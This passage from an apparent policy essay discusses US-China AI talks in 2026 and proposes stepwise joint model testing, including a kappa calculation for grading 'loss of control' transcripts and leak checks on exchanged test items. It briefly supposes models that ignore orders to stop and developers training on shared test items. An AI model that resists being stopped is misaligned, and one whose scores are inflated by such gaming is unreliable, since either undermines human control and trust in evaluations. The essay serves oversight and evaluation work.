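No shared benchmark exists on which to try these rules, but Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that China didn't specify in its announcement what the talks would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

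At their second summit, in Washington in September, the presidents confirmed the dialogue and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert.

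The talks have come closest to a shared benchmark in a New York speech on November 10, when Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This means sharing methods, and he did not mention common test items or results. EconoTimes reports that China's public summary of the dialogue didn't list testing among its subjects.

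Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. However, no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government appears to have announced an exchange of testing methods in Shenzhen. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

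Each side has also stated its limits. Trump said during the Shenzhen visit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) discusses two principles that a Chinese state television post set out before the September talks. The first is to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The second is that the United States must prove that any rules bind its own companies, for instance through third-party audits.

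A benchmark that only measures is probably compatible with all of these positions, since it doesn't regulate anyone and treats both countries' models alike. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports mutual exchange of evaluation methods but says that China would not accept frameworks that the United States defines alone. Giving Beijing a finished copy of CAISI's methods would not meet that condition, but a common specification with test items from both countries would.

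Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On November 30, 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a **Manchester Compact** on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India and Brazil, so the compact could bring in countries that the Network leaves out. Shared tests would fit naturally in the section on independent checks.

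The compact is still a proposal, and a text that 20 governments can accept may be too vague to help a laboratory. Washington may also see it as the globalist regulation that Trump rejects. The compact could probably help a benchmark most in modest ways, by endorsing common reporting rules and inviting other countries to use the results. The two powers have no technical reason to wait for it before running their first comparison, and waiting would delay them by a year.

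### Are talks without verification worth anything?

Sceptics have good reasons to expect little from the dialogue. It has no means of enforcement or verification (War on the Rocks, 2026), and it wouldn't restrain either country's AI development. Similar contacts have failed before. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore interviewed for the article, doubts that the alert system would reduce competition and notes that private companies have no part in it.

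Talks can also become a substitute for results, with officials celebrating each meeting while testers never exchange a file. Voluntary commitments are also easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

Defenders compare the dialogue to **confidence-building measures**, voluntary steps that rivals take to make their behaviour easier for each other to understand. They say it is not meant to be arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it to prevent misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two navies agreed on rules for avoiding incidents at sea. War on the Rocks concedes that such measures are unlikely to deter aggression, but argues that a departure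 from expected behaviour can give early warning. Russia's withdrawal from information sharing would be an example of such a departure, but it came after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, too late to warn of it.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the two powers don't need to trust each other before setting up an alert system, because it depends only on both being vulnerable. The same is true of a shared test for models that criminals could misuse.

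The sceptics are right about secret models. Washington won't learn what a Chinese laboratory has in reserve from an exchange of best practices, nor will Beijing learn what an American one has. But the sceptics are less convincing about open-weight models. A joint test of these could fail or prove useless, but each side could check the other's results. If China reports that V4 solves 62% of a set of public tasks, CAISI can run the tasks itself the same week. Under the Vienna Document, by contrast, a state had to rely heavily on what others declared about their own armies.

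### Four small steps

The seismologists exchanged summaries before full recordings and practised on earthquakes before anyone relied on the system to detect bombs. American and Chinese testers could likewise begin where they have the least to lose. Before the May summit, Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, suggested several of the early steps, including shared terms, technical exchanges on evaluation and parallel exercises.

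| Step | What each side shares | Signs of success | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Definitions and sample transcripts | Graders from both countries classify new transcripts alike | Both sign a glossary but still classify the same transcript differently |
| Parallel tests of an open-weight model | Settings, scores and transcripts | The scores agree, or both sides accept an explanation for the gap | One side publishes late or withholds its transcripts |
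| Exchanged items | 200 harmless items from each | Reviewers find faults and the authors fix them | A country's models improve only on the items it received |
| Closed models | A committed version from each country | Both versions arrive on time, and a government uses the result | Only one country's developers take part |

**A shared vocabulary** can build on existing work. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019 between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Each side has published three reports on AI terms. Agreeing on terms is difficult because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean both safety and security, and Chinese writers use several definitions of "loss of control".

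A signed glossary wouldn't show that the definitions work. The two sides could test them by having American and Chinese graders separately decide whether each of 100 transcripts shows a loss of control. Suppose both say yes to 24 and no to 60, the Americans alone say yes to 10 and the Chinese alone to 6. They agree on 84%, but some of that agreement is luck. The Americans say yes 34% of the time and the Chinese 30%, so guessing at those rates would produce agreement on

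0.34 × 0.30 + 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 56%

of the transcripts. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (0.84 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.63.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The parties might require 0.8 before they build a test on the definition. At 0.63, they should read the 16 disputed transcripts together, rewrite the definition and try again on new transcripts.

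For the **parallel tests**, the five-laboratory comparison described earlier would be enough. It could start before the vocabulary is complete if the tasks have unambiguous answers, like software repairs. Both sides should publish the harness so that anyone can repeat the test. Publishing it would also reduce legal trouble, because American export rules generally don't cover published software. The first scores probably won't agree. The US, British and Singaporean teams got three different results on school arithmetic, but they could find out why, which was the important thing. If American and Chinese laboratories still can't explain a 7-point gap after two or three rounds, they aren't ready to judge a secret model together.

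**Exchanging items** is the first step that requires some trust, since neither side can take an item back. Each side can limit the damage by sharing only harmless items and checking for leaks. To check, each side writes 200 pairs of similar questions, sends one question from each pair, chosen at random, and keeps the other secret. As with the published samples and the sealed items, a much higher score on the shared questions than on the secret ones would suggest that the partner's developers had trained on them. A 12-point gap would be strong evidence with 200 pairs but weak evidence with 50. If the items do leak, the parties can go back to public questions, and they will have given away nothing dangerous.

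**Closed models** come last because a mistake could expose weights or secret questions. A sensible first candidate is a model that its developer already sells and is about to replace, since the theft of its weights would do less harm. Google DeepMind made a similar choice when it used one of its smaller models for the first double-blind test. The two countries could test the outgoing model with the method described earlier, in which developers commit to a version before they see the questions. It would make sense to bring a current model into the guarded room only after that test had worked for both countries.

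Before each step, the two governments should also write down what they will do with the result. According to UK AISI's summary, a 2026 paper on limited resources from the French institute for AI evaluation similarly advises evaluators to establish first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. For example, Washington and Beijing could agree that if any released model ignores orders to stop in more than 1% of runs, either side will report it through the incident channel within two days. The channel would then have at least one clear threshold, and each government could see whether the other respected it.
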